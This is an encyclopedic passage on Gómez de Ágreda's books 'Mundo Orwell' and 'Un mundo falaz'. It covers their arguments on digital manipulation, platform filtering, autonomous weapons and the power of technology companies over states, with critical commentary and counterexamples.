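Gómez de Ágreda has also written two books about manipulation for general readers, both published by Editorial Ariel. *Mundo Orwell* (2019) is about how constant connection changes people's lives and how they can protect themselves. *Un mundo falaz* (2026), roughly "A deceptive world", is about how technology, disinformation and geopolitics shape what people take to be real.

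### A survival manual for connected life

*Mundo Orwell: manual de supervivencia para un mundo hiperconectado* came out on 5 March 2019 and is 432 pages long, according to the English synopsis, Editorial Ariel's *Orwell World* (2019). It appeared 70 years after George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which a totalitarian state constantly watches its citizens and falsifies the past. Gómez de Ágreda used the novel as a starting point for an essay on the manipulation of information, the loss of privacy, the end of work as people knew it and the risks to freedom.

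According to Editorial Ariel's Spanish press sheet for *Mundo Orwell* (2019), Gómez de Ágreda had represented Spain at NATO's cyber defence centre. In the book, he asks what intellectual tools people need to survive in the future and, if possible, benefit from it. He does not argue for or against technology because, according to the press sheet, that future has arrived whether people like it or not.

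Canepa Brandt (2025) summarizes the book in *Mundo Orwell*, a review for a Chilean journal of military studies. The book opens with technological change, which once moved at a fairly steady pace and now leaves behind communities that cannot adapt. The first two chapters deal with digital life. People compare themselves with others and seek approval on social networks, which harms their self-esteem and makes them anxious. Companies use their personal data to send them persuasive messages, some of them disguised advertising.

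Chapters 4 and 5 cover the state and war. Governments erode basic rights by building systems of control in the name of security. Conflict also spreads to computer networks, where small states and loose groups of hackers such as Anonymous can challenge much stronger opponents. In the last chapters, Gómez de Ágreda calls for schools to teach ethics and critical thinking, and for clear limits on what machines may do. He worries that only the rich will be able to afford some of the improvements AI makes possible, but ends hopefully, arguing that well-managed technology can make the world fairer.

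One of the book's main examples of disinformation is Donald Trump's 2016 US presidential campaign, which Canepa Brandt connects with the phrase "alternative facts". The phrase dates from January 2017, after the election. Trump's press secretary had claimed that the inauguration crowd was the largest ever, although photographs showed a bigger one in 2009. When a television interviewer challenged the claim, Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway said the press secretary had given "alternative facts". The episode still fits the book's point that emotion and belief can matter more to people than evidence, but it is a poor example of hidden manipulation because anyone could compare the photographs.

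In the 2020 interview about the book with the Fundación Pablo VI, Gómez de Ágreda explained how the hidden kind works. There is far more information online than anyone can read, and people want to reach what interests them easily and pleasantly. Social networks and other platforms select it for them, so they see the world through a filter someone else has chosen. Each audience sees something different, until they no longer share a language in which to debate. He said that just having a captive audience is a victory at that point.

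He argued that states and the groups that control or buy data have the most influence, but he also assigned some blame to people who pass on false news or put convenience before security and freedom. The book's title is slightly misleading, because in *1984* the state imposes control through fear and torture, whereas Gómez de Ágreda describes people who give away their data for convenience. That is closer to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens take a drug called soma to stay content.

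Gómez de Ágreda also discussed more conventional war in the interview. He compared the advantage that algorithms and mass data give an army to the arrival of iron weapons. He adapted a remark attributed to Albert Einstein, that nobody knew how a third world war would be fought but the fourth would be fought with sticks and stones. Gómez de Ágreda thought the third would itself be fought that way once each side had destroyed the other's digital systems.

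By his count, armed forces already had more than 130 autonomous weapons systems in operation, including air defences against missiles. He thought it realistic to regulate their use but not to ban them, and recalled that a 12th-century church council had tried to ban crossbows without effect. Some later bans have been more successful, with most states giving up chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines by treaty, although some armies still use them.

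### Advice to readers

Each chapter of *Mundo Orwell* ends with a short "survival manual" of practical tips on social networks, disinformation, manipulation and privacy. In a review that is favourable throughout, Canepa Brandt considers these manuals among the most interesting parts of the book and disputes none of its arguments.

Advice of this kind works better against some of the dangers the book describes than others. Readers can check where a story came from before they share it, or refuse an app access to their contacts. They cannot easily tell what a platform has left out, because they never see it, and their own caution does not stop a friend from uploading an address book with their number in it.

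Gómez de Ágreda seems to accept that individual caution is not enough. In the interview, he said that civil society could put pressure on governments and companies only if the public became more aware of what data is worth. He did not expect global rules soon, because each country wanted to extend its sovereignty to the internet. He also said that codes of ethics often hide an unwillingness to pass laws and become mere propaganda, though his doctoral thesis, a year later, drew on more than a hundred of them.

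He was not hopeful about Europe's influence either. Other countries admire its rules without following them, and foreign powers have taken over much of its industry. He said Europe could still contribute a great deal if it united, but that while divided it was only a market for others to exploit.

In October 2019, Gómez spoke on the same subject at TEDxUNebrija. In the talk, *War Within the People*, he described information as a battlefield and argued that companies own people's data.

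*Mundo Orwell* reportedly won the Know Square prize for the best business book of the year, probably for 2019, though Editorial Ariel's 2026 biography of the author does not mention it. Know Square is a Spanish knowledge network whose prize, according to the book site Hablamos de Libros, recognises well-published books that can be useful to businesses.

The publisher released another edition on 29 October 2025, in the 75th anniversary year of Orwell's death. Editorial Ariel's new press sheet, *Mundo Orwell* (2025), describes the book as a warning about where the world is heading and a case for changing direction. In 2019 the emphasis was more on learning to live with the change.

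### How a false world comes to seem real

*Un mundo falaz* followed four months later, on 25 February 2026, and has a wider subject than the first book. Editorial Ariel says it analyses topics ranging from the manipulation of people's thinking to the contest for digital, military and economic dominance, as well as global governance, the rise of Asia and the decline of the classical democracies. The book includes real cases and contributions from international experts, whom the press sheet does not name. According to the publisher, the question is now who defines the truth as well as who has power.

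Gómez de Ágreda had probably worked out part of the argument several years earlier. An essay also called *Un mundo falaz* appeared in *Telos*, the Fundación Telefónica's magazine, in 2022 or later. It is almost certainly his, because it has the same title, refers to life in South Korea and, like the 2021 articles, bases human dignity on the freedom to choose.

The essay argues that most studies of digital disinformation concentrate on the technology and miss two other changes. One is that storytelling has changed from a craft into an industrial and scientific process. Engineers trying to copy human thinking in machines have learned a lot about how it works, and others can use that knowledge to influence people. The other is speed, which leaves people less time to think before they decide.

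One example of the first change is how people tell a friend where to meet them. Someone who arrived early used to send a message naming the bar. Now they send a photograph of a plate of croquettes. The friend learns from it where to go, but also that there is no hurry and that the food looks good. The friend sees the scene through the sender's eyes and may feel that they have experienced it rather than been told about it, even though the sender chose what to put in the frame.

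This does no harm between friends. The essay warns about what happens when algorithms choose the pictures for millions of people. Users then let a program interpret the world for them, out of laziness or to have an excuse if they are wrong. They come to trust the sensors in their devices as much as their own eyes and ears, which the 2021 article with Feijóo identified as a danger of virtual reality. According to the essay, early headsets such as Google Glass are still very far from invisible.

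South Korean identity photographs are a milder case of the same thing. It is hard to get one taken in a studio there without the photographer retouching it. The photographs are supposed to show what people look like, but they partly show what the photographer thinks people should look like. According to the essay, people now expect perfection and would rather give up reality than perfection.

The essay uses autonomous weapons to illustrate the effect of speed. A soldier who pulls the trigger may feel powerful and is formally responsible for what happens, even if a machine did all the work that led to the decision. The essay argues that such a person is really a slave and a scapegoat, because freedom lies in choosing between options, not in carrying out the final act. This also applies to a bank clerk who approves a loan because the software recommends it, and it is a good objection to any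 system in which a person only confirms a result. The objection is weaker where the person has the time, information and authority to say no.

The essay advises readers to ask at least once a day what information is missing. It compares disinformation to the polystyrene in a parcel, which fills the space so that nothing else fits. This advice is more useful than telling people to look out for lies, because a selection of true stories can mislead them just as well.

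### Asia and the democracies

Gómez de Ágreda's interest in how democracies are losing ground also goes back to the first book. He said in 2020 that "our" values and system of government were incompatible with the new reality. The reason he gave for the loss of debate helps explain why. Voters in a democracy have to debate the same facts before they can choose between policies, and they cannot if each group sees different ones. An authoritarian government depends less on open debate and can use the same technology to watch its people.

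*El gran sueño de China*, which won the Know Square prize in 2022, develops the comparison in more detail. Its author, Claudio F. González, is probably Gómez de Ágreda's co-author Claudio Feijóo. According to Hablamos de Libros's summary, the Chinese state offers its citizens economic and physical security, and uses technology to give them an inseparable mixture of convenience and control. González thinks Europeans fear that an autocracy might work better than their democracies. He argues that Europeans should study the Chinese model when deciding what they want for themselves, though he does not want Europe to adopt it.

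However, Asia's rise does not imply democracy's decline. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are rich, highly connected and democratic. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted against it within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Autocracies also have their own information problems. Officials who fear punishment hide bad news, so leaders may understand their country less well than they would with a free press.

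### Three companies and the power of states

Gómez de Ágreda made his strongest claim about companies in September 2026, in his El Plural interview about the book. The headline quotes him as saying that three big technology companies, which it does not name, have "absolute control over reality" and more power than states. The journalist, Rubén Sánchez, introduces the book as an account of how algorithms take away people's "cognitive sovereignty", which seems to mean their ability to make up their own minds.

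In 2020 he put states first among the main actors, alongside groups that control or buy data. He now puts the companies ahead of states. The 2019 talk was already about companies that own people's data, and his idea of a platform as a filter has hardly changed.

Generative AI, which produces new text, images and video on request, strengthens this older argument more than it replaces it. When *Mundo Orwell* was published, the main worry was that platforms chose which existing messages each person saw. The *Telos* essay already discusses deepfakes, realistic fake videos that can make anyone look like Tom Cruise or Barack Obama. A campaign can now cheaply produce a different message for every reader, and the same company may run both the program that writes the messages and the platform that delivers them.

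There is some evidence that a company can limit what a state does. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. Ukraine had to accept his decision because it had no equivalent network.

States can also overrule companies, as the United States did with TikTok, though this example doesn't directly address the book's argument. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the country. ByteDance fought the law as far as the Supreme Court and lost. President Trump postponed enforcement several times, but in January 2026 a new, mostly American-owned company took over. It also took charge of retraining the algorithm that selects videos for American users, which is the kind of control over reality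 that worries Gómez de Ágreda.

The United States is unusually powerful, but other states can do this too. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X, Musk's social network, blocked, and the block lasted more than five weeks, until the company obeyed the court's orders. A country with a smaller market might not have succeeded.

"Absolute control" is harder to defend than "more power than states". During the 2020 American election, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the usual feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, the change had greatly altered what these users saw but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. This suggests that a platform can control what people see without controlling what they believe. However, the experiment was short and most of the users had been on the platforms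 for years, so it cannot rule out a slower influence.

The *Telos* essay gives another reason for doubt. It argues that every culture tells stories and lies in its own way, so deceiving people from an unfamiliar culture is very difficult. Companies that serve the whole world would face the same difficulty, unless they learn enough about each country from the data they collect to overcome it.
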